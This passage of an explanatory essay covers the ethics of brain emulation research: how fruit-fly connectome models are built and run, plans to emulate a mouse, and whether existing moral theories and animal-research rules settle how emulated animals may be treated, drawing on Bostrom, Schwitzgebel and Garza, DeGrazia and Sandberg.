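# The ethics of brain emulation research: whether existing moral theories settle it, and whether experiments should wait

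## What brain emulation research is, and the two questions it raises

Brain emulation is software that reproduces the causal workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for the idea in 2008. *Feasibility of whole brain emulation* (Sandberg, 2013) describes the full goal as scanning one brain's structure in detail and writing a software model that behaves in essentially the same way. Nobody has achieved this for any animal, but researchers have copied the wiring of a fruit fly's brain into a computer and reproduced some recognisable fly behaviour. At least one company plans to try a mouse next. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

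If hurting a mouse is wrong because of what goes on in its brain, then it may also be possible to hurt a working copy of that brain. People disagree about two separate questions this raises. The first is whether existing moral theories and research rules already settle how to do such work. The second is whether the experiments should wait until people agree on the ethics.

### Emulation and simulation

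Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of model, following the 2008 roadmap. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs, by whatever internal means. An emulation does so by running the same internal causal process, "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which would most likely make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions. An emulation of the diarist's brain would either retrieve the memory or fail to find it.

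Research on flies shows the same contrast. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a virtual insect from the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, with an anatomically accurate body controlled by an artificial neural network. The network learned from recordings of real flies to mimic how they walk and fly. The virtual insect moves very much like a fly, but nobody copied the network from a fly's brain.

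Because the definition refers to a chosen level of detail, a model can copy a brain's wiring, ignore its chemistry, and still count as an emulation at the level of wiring. Its fidelity is how much of the original's structure and activity it reproduces. Zanichelli and colleagues treat that as a separate measurement, so a model can count as an emulation even if its fidelity is low. They also say that nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs.

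### How to build a fly in software

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. To make one, technicians chemically fix a dead animal's brain, stain it with heavy metals, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each section with an electron microscope. Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images for the fruit fly connectome, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). Software then traces each neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes, which is the slow part. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, puts the human proofreading behind the first version of FlyWire, a map of a female fly's brain, at 33 person-years.

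The result is in effect a very large table that gives the number of synapses (points of contact) from each neuron to every other. A simulation also needs a sign and a weight for each connection. The sign shows whether a signal makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Electron microscope images do not show this directly, so Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used machine predictions of which chemical transmitter each synapse releases. They classed a neuron as inhibitory if more than half of its output sites appeared to release GABA or glutamate. They classed all others as excitatory, including the roughly 7 per cent that release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine, whose real effects are more complicated. The weight of a connection is its number of synapses multiplied by 0.275 millivolts, positive if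 the connection is excitatory and negative if it is inhibitory.

Next comes a rule for what a neuron does with its input. Shiu and colleagues used one of the simplest available, the leaky integrate-and-fire model:

$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \frac{g_i - (v_i - V_{\text{rest}})}{T_{\text{mbr}}} \qquad\qquad \frac{dg_i}{dt} = -\frac{g_i}{\tau}$$

Here $v_i$ is the voltage across the membrane of neuron $i$, and $V_{\text{rest}}$ is its resting value, −52 millivolts. The term $(v_i - V_{\text{rest}})$ is the leak, which pulls the voltage back more strongly the further it is from rest. $T_{\text{mbr}}$, which is 20 milliseconds, sets how slowly the voltage changes. The input to the neuron is $g_i$, and the second equation makes it fade with a time constant $\tau$ of 5 milliseconds. When another neuron $j$ fires, the program waits 1.8 milliseconds and then adds the weight of the connection from $j$ to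 $i$ to $g_i$. If $v_i$ reaches −45 millivolts, neuron $i$ fires, returns to −52 and cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds. Arithmetic from the published values implies that a resting neuron needs simultaneous input through roughly 160 excitatory synapses to fire.

Every neuron in the model follows the same equations with the same constants, and only the wiring differs. Shiu and colleagues tuned just one number themselves, the 0.275 millivolts, which they chose so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive a particular feeding neuron to about 80 per cent of its maximum.

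To run the model, the experimenter picks sensory neurons whose function biologists already know, makes them fire at a set rate, and lets the activity spread through the network. The experimenter then records how a few output neurons respond. If the model controls a virtual body, a programmer must also decide how much turning or walking a given firing rate should produce.

### What people have run so far

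The model that Shiu and colleagues published in *Nature* in October 2024 contained 127,400 neurons. Simulating one second of its activity took about five minutes on a single processor thread, so it did not need a supercomputer. The researchers concentrated on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. Activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons activated MN9 in every run. When the researchers shuffled the connection weights at random, MN9 became active in only 1 run out of 100, which is good evidence that the response depended on the fly's actual wiring.

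They then checked predictions from the model against living flies, using light to switch chosen neurons on or off. Of 164 predictions, 91 per cent held. That figure somewhat overstates how well the model predicts, because many of the tests came from a screen of 106 cell types, most of which did not make the fly extend its proboscis when activated. A model that always predicted no extension would have scored about 87 per cent on the screen (calculated from the paper's counts). Without the screen, Shiu and colleagues report 84 per cent, which is still a striking result for a model with one tuned number.

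Every neuron in the model is silent until something drives it, so inhibiting a quiet neuron has no effect, which is apparently why the model got some inhibitory cell types wrong. The model also lacks hormones and other slow chemical signals, direct electrical junctions between cells, hunger and learning. A bitter taste can suppress feeding in the model only if glutamate is assumed to inhibit neurons rather than excite them.

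In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that employs Shiu, connected this model to a simulated body. Andregg (2026) announced the work in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), published two days later, describes the engineering and makes much more modest claims. The body is a published model with 87 joints that moves in a physics simulator. The brain model and the body exchange information every 15 milliseconds. Virtual sugar touching the legs or proboscis activates taste neurons in the brain model, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae. To control the body, the program reads a handful of neurons: two for steering, one for forward speed, a few for grooming, and MN9 for feeding. A living fly has more than a thousand neurons carrying commands from brain to body. In Eon's video the fly walks to some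 food, stops to clean itself, walks on and eats.

The copied brain contributes less to the fly's behaviour than the video suggests. The signal to start grooming comes from copied wiring, but the leg movements come from controllers that learned to imitate walking flies, so the animal is part emulation and part simulation. Eon's engineers set by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body. The fly also has a model of the visual system, whose effect on behaviour Eon calls "decorative" for now. Eon warns against taking the result as proof that structure alone is enough to recover everything a fly does.

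The "91% behavior accuracy" that Andregg credits to the uploaded fly comes from Shiu and colleagues' tests of the model without a body, mostly on predictions about single cell types. Eon's technical account reports no accuracy test of the embodied fly. Eon also says the brain model has about 140,000 neurons, while The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* says over 125,000. The better figure is the original paper's 127,400.

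*Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) followed with a bigger map, covering the wiring of a male fly's whole central nervous system. It was published in *Cell* on 3 September 2026, although the data had been public since 8 June. The map behind Eon's fly covered only the brain, while this one includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, which carries commands towards the muscles. The preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), gives 166,691 neurons. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) gives 125 million connections and describes the map as the largest brain map to date by number of neurons. The reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*.

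Within days people were making it play video games. Alex Wormuth, a software engineer, connected the map to the 1990s shooter *Doom*. His program converts each frame of the game into stimulation for 3,335 light-sensing neurons and 811 colour-sensing ones, then converts the resulting activity into moves and shots. Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026) reported that the fly still could not survive after thousands of rounds. Accounts of the program's reinforcement signal differ. Wormuth, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, says that damage in the game triggers a pulse to two dopamine cells, while Business Standard's *From dancing to playing poker* (2026), a reprint from the *New York Times*, says the signal comes when the fly kills an enemy. Another developer got a fly to parallel park, and described the general aim as finding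 "the dumbest thing we can make it do". By late September, a public list included hundreds of such demonstrations, according to Webb's *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome* (2026).

Most of these demonstrations reveal little about flies. Mineault, who looked for the source code, found that the majority do not run a full loop from sensation through the brain to movement. One popular demonstration used the rhythm game *Beat Saber*, but its maker told people that it had learned a single track and hardly used what the fly saw. In other projects, a flexible trained program added on top of the connectome is mainly responsible for the behavior. The demonstrations are better evidence of how easy such projects have become. The connectome is free to download, and one developer had an AI coding tool write her entire project, for fun.

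### Plans for the mouse

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, some 500 times as many as a fly's. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated in 2023 that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for human proofreading, and would take up to 17 years. Twenty electron microscopes would have to run continuously for about five of those years. The essay argues that the cost has since fallen to about $100 million and the time to five years. It attributes the drop to a method of swelling brain tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can see the connections, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and better automatic proofreading from Google.

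Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of recent work on larval zebrafish at roughly $100 per neuron, compared with $16,500 for the first worm connectome. At $100 each, a mouse brain's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, the bottom of Wellcome's range for proofreading. The new estimate of $100 million works out to less than $1.50 per neuron, so the plan depends on a further drop of about seventyfold, using methods that nobody has yet shown working on a whole mouse brain.

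According to The Decoder, Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, which is less time than the optimistic estimate for the mapping alone, and the map is only the first part. Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross has called the step from fly to mouse "one of scale, not of kind", in a post that Futurism quotes, but the difference seems to be more than scale. In the fly, researchers could check a simple model against decades of work on named neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of single cells to cover only a small part of larger brains for the foreseeable future, so a mouse model would have many more unknown values and much less data to test them against.

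SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* describes a model of the mouse cortex, the brain's outer layer, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, running on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Its builders assembled it from databases of cell types and connections. It models mouse cortex in general rather than copying a particular mouse's, so it doesn't meet the definition of an emulation.

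### Sentience and moral status

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. A thermostat and a person with a hand on a stove both react to heat, but only the person feels pain. Webb uses "sentience" more broadly, for the capacity to feel and experience, and keeps "consciousness" for self-awareness, while many philosophers use "consciousness" for having any experience at all. The good or bad feeling matters ethically because it lets things go well or badly from the creature's own point of view. Reacting to damage is not enough to establish sentience, and people who have looked closely at the fly models disagree about whether anyone can rule it out in those models.

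A being has moral status if its interests count for its own sake. Kicking a stranger's dog is wrong because of what it does to the dog, even if the owner doesn't mind, whereas smashing the stranger's laptop is wrong because of what it does to the stranger. Many philosophers hold that sentience is enough for moral status. Others base it on rational agency, species membership or relationships, and some think it comes in degrees. An emulation is a hard case for all these views because it may share an animal's inner organisation but has no body, no species in the usual sense and a different substrate (the material a mind runs on).

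### Where a framework might be enough

Suppose a laboratory tests a painkiller by stimulating the pain pathways of a high-fidelity mouse emulation ten thousand times, resetting the software to the same saved state after every run. Do existing frameworks settle whether this is permissible? That depends on what one means by a framework.

"Theory" might mean a moral theory, which is a general account of what makes acts right or wrong, such as utilitarianism or Kantian ethics. A moral theory is enough if it gives an answer once somebody supplies the facts. For brain emulation, it would have to settle whether pain in software counts morally, whether ten thousand runs from one saved state are ten thousand pains or the same pain repeated, and whether that difference matters. A theory can do all this and still leave people unable to decide, because nobody can supply the facts.

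Or one might mean the research rules that review boards and laboratories apply, such as the duty to reduce animal pain or to use no more animals than a study needs. Committees have to be able to use these rules in routine reviews. But a committee can't clearly apply the duty to use few animals to the painkiller study until someone decides how many animals the study uses, which could be ten thousand, one, or none. The committee could hold a good moral theory and still not know how to apply the rule.

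Even good rules have no effect unless a review board, funder, journal or regulator has the authority to apply them. A board whose remit covers living animals has a say when researchers implant electrodes in a mouse or kill it for its brain, but may have none when they run a copy of that brain. The hobbyists of September 2026 used a connection map available as a 1.1-gigabyte file under an open licence (Popular AI, 2026, *Fruit fly brain AI is real*), so they needed no animal and nobody's permission.

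Someone who says that existing ethics is enough may be right about moral theory but wrong about institutions, and critics may be attacking a claim that nobody made. These problems also need different solutions. Filling a gap in moral theory requires philosophical work, which can take decades. Unclear rules need clearer drafting, and creating a missing institution requires funding and legislation.

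### Four combinations

Whether existing moral theories can settle the ethics of brain emulation research does not determine whether experiments should wait. The theories could be sufficient and still imply that an experiment is wrong. If they are insufficient, that is a reason to wait only if the experiments could do serious harm in the meantime and waiting would help to fill the gap. A reasonable person could therefore combine either answer to the first question with either answer to the second.

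| | Experiments may go ahead | Experiments should wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Existing frameworks are enough** | Judge each experiment by the theories and rules already in hand, as with any other study. | The frameworks already give an answer, and it is "not yet": do not run something that might suffer until there is a way to tell, or until a board exists that can enforce the rules. |
| **Existing frameworks are not enough** | The theory has gaps, but work on simple animals risks little and turns up facts that a better theory would need. | Nobody can yet say what would wrong an emulation, so nobody should make one capable of being wronged. |

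Anyone who calls for waiting also has to say until when. A moratorium is an agreed halt to a kind of research, either for a fixed time or until some condition is met. The condition might be a working test for sentience, a new review board, or an ethical consensus. An ethical consensus means broad agreement among experts or the public on whether and how the research may be done, and it may never be reached.

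An answer to whether experiments should wait must also specify which experiments. Slicing and mapping a brain is different from running the resulting emulation, and running a feeding circuit for one second is very different from stimulating pain pathways ten thousand times. Someone could consistently allow people to make an emulated fly play *Doom* while asking them to hold off on emulating a mouse.

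## The case that existing moral theories already cover emulation

People who think existing ethics is enough for brain emulation are mostly making a claim about moral theory, and they leave review boards and regulators aside. Their argument has four steps:

1. Moral theories give a being moral status because of properties it has, such as sentience or rational agency.
2. The definitions of these properties do not mention nerve tissue or any other material.
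3. So an emulation with the relevant property has moral status, and an emulation without it does not.
4. Whatever people still do not know is therefore a fact about the emulation rather than a gap in ethics.

A law against poisoning works in much the same way. It doesn't list every poison, so it already covers a compound that a chemist will invent next year. Somebody will have to test whether the compound is poisonous, but the legislature won't have to amend the law.

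In *Robots with Moral Status?*, DeGrazia (2022) defends the link between properties and moral status by appealing to interests. He argues that only a being with interests can have moral status, and that giving no weight to a being that has them would be a kind of bigotry. Since only a being that finds some things pleasant or unpleasant can care what happens to it, he concludes that sentience is necessary and sufficient for moral status. He admits that he hasn't proved this, and invites unconvinced readers to treat the rest of his paper as an account of how to think about robots if sentience is what matters.

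The argument defines sentience as a capacity for good and bad experiences, but that capacity might still require living neurons. Similarly, a lead statue can't fly, even though the definition of flight doesn't mention materials. Someone who believes that sentience requires living neurons can accept the whole argument and still expect every emulation to lack moral status. DeGrazia keeps an open mind about which materials can support consciousness, because nobody knows which theory of mind and body is correct.

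### Bostrom's list and the two non-discrimination principles

Bostrom (2001), in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, set out seven short principles, which he revised in 2005. One is that substrate is morally irrelevant unless it affects how a being functions or whether it is conscious. Another is that a being's origin, including deliberate design, does not change its moral status. The rest are mostly about what creators owe:

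- The interests of existing people should guide the creation of new beings, but once a new being exists, its own interests count too.
- It is generally wrong to create a person whose life one expects not to be worth living.
- Creators have some reason, which other reasons can outweigh, to choose the possible being with the best expected life.
- Creators should make fair provision for the beings they create.
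- Creators share responsibility for what a being does, to the extent that they controlled what sort of being it would be.

Most of this is familiar from the ethics of having children, and it applies fairly easily to a laboratory. Bostrom adds that people should avoid acting now in ways that will hurt someone who comes into existence later, so a researcher can't excuse an overnight pain study by pointing out that the emulation didn't exist when she scheduled it. If two versions of a mouse emulation would serve a navigation study equally well and only one could feel pain, the laboratory should build the one that couldn't. The principle about lives not worth living is stated only for persons, so extending it to mice would need a separate argument.

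Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a book chapter from 2014, made the claims about substrate and origin more exact. Under their Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, two beings have the same moral status if they function alike and have the same conscious experience, whatever each is made of. Under their Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination, two beings that match in these ways have the same moral status however each came into existence. (Ontogeny is a being's developmental history.)

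They argue that rejecting the substrate principle would be like racism, because what a mind runs on matters no more in itself than skin colour. On origin, they point out that even people who oppose human cloning generally accept that a cloned baby would have the same moral status as any other baby. Origin can still matter indirectly. If a procedure during pregnancy caused a child to develop without a brain, the child's moral status would differ because it had no mind, just as it would if the cause were natural. Creators may also have special duties to what they create, as parents do.

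Both principles are hard to deny, partly because they claim little. Skin colour makes no difference to whether a person feels pain, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky acknowledge that substrate might. Their principle avoids this difficulty by applying only where experience is already the same. Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About?* reaches a similar conclusion by imagining a person who wakes up next to an atom-for-atom copy. Neither can tell from the inside which of the two they are, so the essay gives both equal moral weight. But that test works for software only if the software already has experiences.

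The principles also don't determine the moral status of a partial copy. The 2024 fly model has no hormones, hunger or learning, so it doesn't function as a fly does, and nobody can use either principle to show that it has a fly's moral status. For a model like that, the argument has to rest on the simpler claim that anything sentient has some moral status. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also make this claim, and hold that without a strong enough reason it is wrong to inflict pain on a mouse or on any sentient AI system, even one without language.

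### The No-Relevant-Difference Argument

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that some possible AIs deserve about as much moral consideration as human beings. They use "AI" to mean an artificial being with human-like reasoning and a human-like capacity for joy and suffering. Their first premise is that if one being deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain why. Their second is that some possible AIs do not differ from human beings in any relevant respect.

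Schwitzgebel and Garza defend the premise about relevant differences on the grounds that ethics would be arbitrary without it. Under the premise, anyone who wants to treat two beings differently has to name a difference that justifies it, or face a suspicion of bias. The premise leaves open which differences are relevant, so a Kantian can choose rationality and a utilitarian can choose pleasure and pain. Schwitzgebel and Garza narrow the options a little by holding that only psychological and social properties matter directly, and that a being's body or internal architecture matters only through its effects on those. They note in support that all the well-known modern secular accounts of moral status already work this way.

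The objections they consider are all aimed at the other premise, that some possible AIs are relevantly like us.

One objection is that every artificial being would lack something important, such as consciousness, free will or insight. Schwitzgebel and Garza link these doubts to John Searle, Ada Lovelace and Roger Penrose, and reply that none of them ruled out all artificial minds. Searle, for example, saw no reason in principle why a machine couldn't understand Chinese. This reply is enough for their argument, which requires only that one AI could have these properties. But it does little to show that a brain emulation could have them, because Searle's doubts were about computers that run programs, and an emulation is a program.

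Another objection is that AIs would be easy to copy or back up, so destroying one would matter less than killing a person. Schwitzgebel and Garza answer that someone could make an AI as fragile and unique as a human being. They accept that having backups would probably change what people owe an AI, but they are unsure how.

Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that we can have obligations to beings outside our own social contract. Their example is an intelligent alien, whom it would be wrong to torture without a very compelling reason even though no alien has made a contract with us.

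The last objection is that an AI owes its existence to its maker, who may therefore end it at will. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a robot that costs $10 a month to maintain, whose owner would rather spend the money on a magazine subscription. They compare the owner with a couple who painlessly kill their son on his ninth birthday so that they can afford a boat, and who argue that he had eight happy years he would otherwise have missed. The comparison works well for a robot with a human-like mind. For an emulated mouse, the closer comparison is a steer that a rancher raises kindly for slaughter, and they say they aren't sure whether the rancher's argument fails. A laboratory that planned to delete a contented mouse emulation could use the rancher's argument, but not one planning a painful study, because the argument assumes that the animal's life is good overall.

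Schwitzgebel and Garza offer a second argument for the same conclusion. If one small part of a person's brain is replaced with an artificial part that contributes identically to the person's psychology, the person keeps their rights. The same is true of each further replacement, so the person still has those rights when the whole brain is artificial. Schwitzgebel and Garza count conscious experience as part of the psychology that each replacement preserves, so the argument can't persuade anyone who thinks that consciousness would fade along the way.

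They mention that one could make the main argument with "mammals" in place of "human beings", but they don't develop that version, which is the one relevant to the mouse.

### Pinching an emulated mouse's tail

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposed judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. In a passage quoted in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he writes that if pinching a living mouse's tail is cruel, the same cruel impulse is present when someone pinches the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. Suppose a bored technician does this by sending the emulation the signals that a pinched tail would send to a real brain. Does it matter which moral theory one applies?

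Utilitarians judge acts by their effects on well-being, so they would ask whether the pinch causes an unpleasant experience, how bad and how long it is, and what good comes of it. If the emulation feels pain and the technician gets only a moment's amusement, the pinch is wrong. If the emulation feels nothing, the pinch is harmless unless it affects someone else. In a painkiller trial, they would weigh the pain against the expected benefit to patients and ask whether milder pinches would do.

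Kantians traditionally base full moral status on rational agency, roughly the ability to examine one's reasons and act on them. A mouse lacks this, so a faithful copy of a mouse would too. Kant still thought that people should avoid cruelty to animals, because it hardens them towards other people. On his view, the technician's pinch is wrong if pinching an emulation has the same effect, which is a question about human psychology. Some modern Kantians, such as Christine Korsgaard, argue that people owe duties to animals directly, because things can go well or badly for an animal from its own point of view. They would need to know whether this is also true of the emulation.

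Contractualists ask which rules reasonable people would agree to live by, but neither mice nor their emulations can take part in an agreement. Sætra (2021), in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, describes one solution, in which human guardians represent beings that can't represent themselves. He also cites a contract theorist who warns that including too many beings would dilute morality. A guardian for the emulated mouse could object to the pinch only if the emulation had interests to protect. Without guardians, the only possible complaints are those people make on their own behalf.

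Virtue ethicists ask what an act shows about a person's character. A technician who pinches an emulation for fun, believing that it suffers, is cruel even if he is wrong about the suffering, but a colleague who sends the same signals to test the software, with good grounds for thinking it feels nothing, is not cruel. Coeckelbergh (2010) points out in *Robot rights?* that this indirect approach lets virtue ethicists avoid the strict criteria that robots fail under other theories. They still need evidence about sentience to judge whether the colleague's belief was reasonable.

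If the emulation feels pain, adherents of all four theories can condemn a pointless pinch, although a traditional Kantian, or a contractualist who rejects guardians, would condemn it only for the sake of people. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026) discusses a book by the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who says that every ethical view he considers reasonable includes a duty to avoid causing gratuitous suffering. If the emulation feels nothing, utilitarians no longer have an objection, but Kantians and virtue ethicists may still worry about the technician.

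A painkiller trial would divide the theories more sharply. A utilitarian would accept a great deal of mouse pain for a large enough medical benefit, and a guardian might not. But they would disagree in the same way about a trial on living mice. This is probably the best evidence that existing theories cover emulation, because once the facts of the case are known, the remaining disagreement is an old one about animal experiments.

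### What to do without the facts

Nobody can say whether an emulation feels anything, and that is the most important fact. DeGrazia calls this problem daunting but says people can't ethically avoid it once machine consciousness begins to seem possible. Bostrom (2018), in *The Interests of Digital Minds*, imagines two pest exterminators who have sealed a building and are about to release the gas when one of them hears what might be knocking. The other asks whether he is certain and, when he says no, tells him to start fumigating. Their uncertainty doesn't excuse releasing the gas.

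It's an easy case, however, because a human life may be at stake and opening the door takes almost no effort. Bostrom accordingly advises only some precautions, especially those that take little money or effort. To decide on more demanding ones, a laboratory needs a rule for acting under uncertainty, and there are several to choose from.

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a mouse emulation is sentient. If it is, a planned experiment would cause it 500 units of suffering. A virtual painkiller would prevent this but lose data worth 10 units. Someone who follows expected value multiplies the harm by its probability, gets 5, and decides that the painkiller isn't worth it. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong use the same figures to show how precaution differs from expected value. Precaution is a separate rule only if it sometimes means accepting the 10-unit loss to avoid the worst outcome.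 Sandberg's rule, "better safe than sorry", is to assume that an emulated animal may well be as sentient as the real one and to avoid causing it pain, perhaps by using virtual painkillers or leaving out the pain system. Schwitzgebel and Garza suggest considering an Excluded Middle Policy, under which people would create only AIs whose moral status is clear, which would rule out building the mouse emulation.

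A utilitarian with one theory and one estimate of the odds could therefore get three different recommendations: skipping the painkiller, giving it, or not building the mouse. Appealing to caution doesn't settle which is right, since people can be cautious about different things. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong contrast Birch's precautions, which put the burden of proof on anyone who risks harming a possibly sentient being, with an approach drawn from John Stuart Mill, which puts it on anyone who wants to restrict what others may do.

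A defender of existing theory can fairly reply that none of these rules is new. Doctors once left a patient, Kate Bainbridge, on a breathing tube for months without sedation because they wrongly assumed that she was unconscious. As Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out, ordinary expected-value reasoning is enough to show that this was wrong. Existing ethics can handle cases where the possible suffering is great and the precaution is easy. When the precaution is burdensome and the chance of suffering is small or unknown, the rules conflict, and choosing between them is a moral decision that no discovery about the emulation would settle. The argument's fourth step is therefore too strong.

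### Accounts that reject the first step

The argument also assumes that a being's moral status depends on its properties, which some philosophers reject. In *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025) argue that traditional criteria such as sentience, rationality and species membership are too centred on human beings and too concerned with a thing's essence. In their view, moral status comes from how people and other beings relate to one another.

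One reason for this is the problem of other minds. Coeckelbergh, in *Do zombie robots have rights?*, argues that theories based on inner properties face the question of how anyone can know for sure that a being has a given mental state. They also have trouble with consistency, much as a theory based on rationality has trouble with human infants. He proposes starting from how a being's features appear to us within a particular relationship and society, without requiring certainty about what the being is really like. Gunkel's version differs somewhat, according to *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI*. He grounds moral status directly in how people respond to another being when they meet it, while Coeckelbergh makes a robot's standing depend on its value to the people who relate to it.

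The relational approach is attractive for brain emulation because people can apply it without first solving the problem of consciousness. If an emulated mouse has a body on a screen and flinches when pinched, a relationalist already has some basis for judging its moral status.

However, the same emulation could run with the screen switched off. Its inner workings would not change, but nobody could see it flinch, and there might be no relationship at all. Schwitzgebel and Garza describe a related problem with ASIMO, Honda's childlike robot. After watching it perform at Disneyland, Schwitzgebel thought he would be very reluctant to shoot it, although he and Garza assume it is no more conscious than a laptop. A conscious being in a plain box, by contrast, might get far too little sympathy. Sætra objects that relationalism puts human perceptions and values back at the centre, which its supporters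 say they want to avoid, and that it indirectly relies on properties. The ASIMO example seems to support him, since people warm to the robot largely because of its big dark eyes and nervous way of running.

These replies count heavily against the view that relationships are the only source of moral status, but they don't show that relationships are irrelevant. Schwitzgebel and Garza themselves think that people who create a mind owe it more than they owe a stranger, much as parents owe more to their own children.

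Other accounts tie moral status to species. These accounts are appealing because they explain why a newborn baby has full moral status even though some animals can reason better. In reply, Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a society in which some people have artificial brains and neither they nor their friends know it. They argue that it would be a cruel mistake to give a friend lower moral status after finding out. DeGrazia predicts a "new speciesism" that denies moral status to artificial beings regardless of what they can feel.

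The usual species view holds that being human gives a being special moral standing. A living mouse lacks that standing too, so the view gives no reason to treat an emulated mouse worse than a living one. Treating it worse would need another justification, most likely that the original mouse is alive.

Philosophers who value life as such argue that every organism has needs, and that things can go well or badly for it even if it feels nothing. DeGrazia answers that a car needs oil and a painting needs protection from vandals, yet neither has interests, because neither has a point of view. He adds that he would accept that a corpse had moral status if someone convinced him it was sentient. His examples may not persuade someone who sees a difference between a plant's needs and a car's. But even if being alive is enough for moral status, that excludes emulations only if being alive is also necessary.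 Every serious candidate for moral status so far has been alive, which DeGrazia attributes to the lack of strong non-living candidates.

The view that only living things matter still covers the emulated mouse, because it implies that the mouse has no moral status. Such views are evidence that moral theories disagree about emulation, not that they fail to cover it.

### Whether covering a case settles it

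That disagreement would remain even if everyone knew all the facts. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong report that many philosophers think consciousness is enough for moral status, others think it is necessary, and others think it is neither, and that the debates are "far from settled". In an interview with Qureshi and Wiblin, the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen describes minds that might have sophisticated agency and no experience, or experience that never feels good or bad. In a living mouse, agency and feeling presumably come together, so people can protect it without deciding which one matters. An emulation might seek food, avoid danger and learn from its mistakes without feeling anything. Someone who bases moral status on that kind of agency would protect it and DeGrazia would not, and they could not settle who was right by running more experiments.

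People can also reject a theory because of its verdict. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong consider the principle that moral concern should be proportional to a being's capacity for pleasure and pain. If an insect has at least a millionth of a human's capacity, the world's 10<sup>19</sup> or so insects count for at least as much as 10 trillion people, more than a thousand times the number alive. Both accept that this follows, but one author is tempted to conclude that humanity doesn't deserve its usual priority, while the other would rather change the principle. A laboratory running enormous numbers of emulated flies could face the same choice. Schwitzgebel and Garza suggest that strange artificial minds might even destabilise human ethics as a whole.

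The four-step argument shows that the common excuse that the mouse is only software isn't enough to defend the painful study. On most theories, being software matters only if it affects what the mouse can feel or do. But the argument doesn't settle how a laboratory should run the study. Bostrom, who has argued since 2001 that substrate is irrelevant, suggested in his 2018 paper that something like the rules for animal experiments might guide research on digital creatures. He also warned that digital minds may differ from animal minds in many ways, so researchers can't assume that what is appropriate for one is appropriate for the other.

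## The case for extending the rules of animal research

Some people take a middle position between relying on existing moral theory and calling for a new one. They accept that today's research rules don't mention emulated animals but think reviewers can extend them by analogy. The main text for this view is *Ethics of brain emulations*, which Sandberg published four years before Bostrom suggested adapting the rules for animal experiments.

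### The principle of analogy

MercatorNet's *What if software could suffer?* quotes Sandberg's advice that researchers should suppose an emulation "could have the same mental properties" as the animal it copies, and should "treat it correspondingly". Sandberg wants researchers to act as though an emulated mouse might feel pain, but doesn't claim that it does. On this view, how they should treat the emulation depends on what people think they owe the living animal. If a committee would let a researcher pinch living mice in a painkiller trial, it could approve the same trial on an emulation.

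Sandberg's main reason is that wrongly assuming a program can't feel is worse than wrongly assuming it can. Researchers who treat an unfeeling program like a mouse lose some time and data, but if they leave a feeling one unprotected, they may hurt it badly and often. He doubts that people will ever agree on whether a program can feel. He also worries about motives, because a researcher who decides that a simulation can't feel anything saves herself work and arguments with colleagues, and then has a reason not to reopen the question.

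The rules for animal research already exist, so reviewers would not have to work out from scratch what counts as mistreating a rodent. In an interview carried by MacSurfer, Sandberg says that these regulations "take a very stern view" of pinching a lab rat's tail.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky's substrate principle applies only to beings that have the same conscious experience. Sandberg's principle tells people what to do when they don't know whether the experience is the same, so it is much more useful to a laboratory. It is also easier to dispute, because it is one of several rules for acting under uncertainty.

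Michael Cook, who edits MercatorNet, thinks the whole line of thought is a reductio ad absurdum. If concern for suffering leads to enforceable rights for software, he argues, perhaps people have misunderstood animal rights. But Sandberg's principle doesn't determine how much anyone owes a mouse. Someone who thinks people owe mice nothing can apply it and conclude that they owe emulated mice nothing either.

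### The three Rs and an emulated mouse

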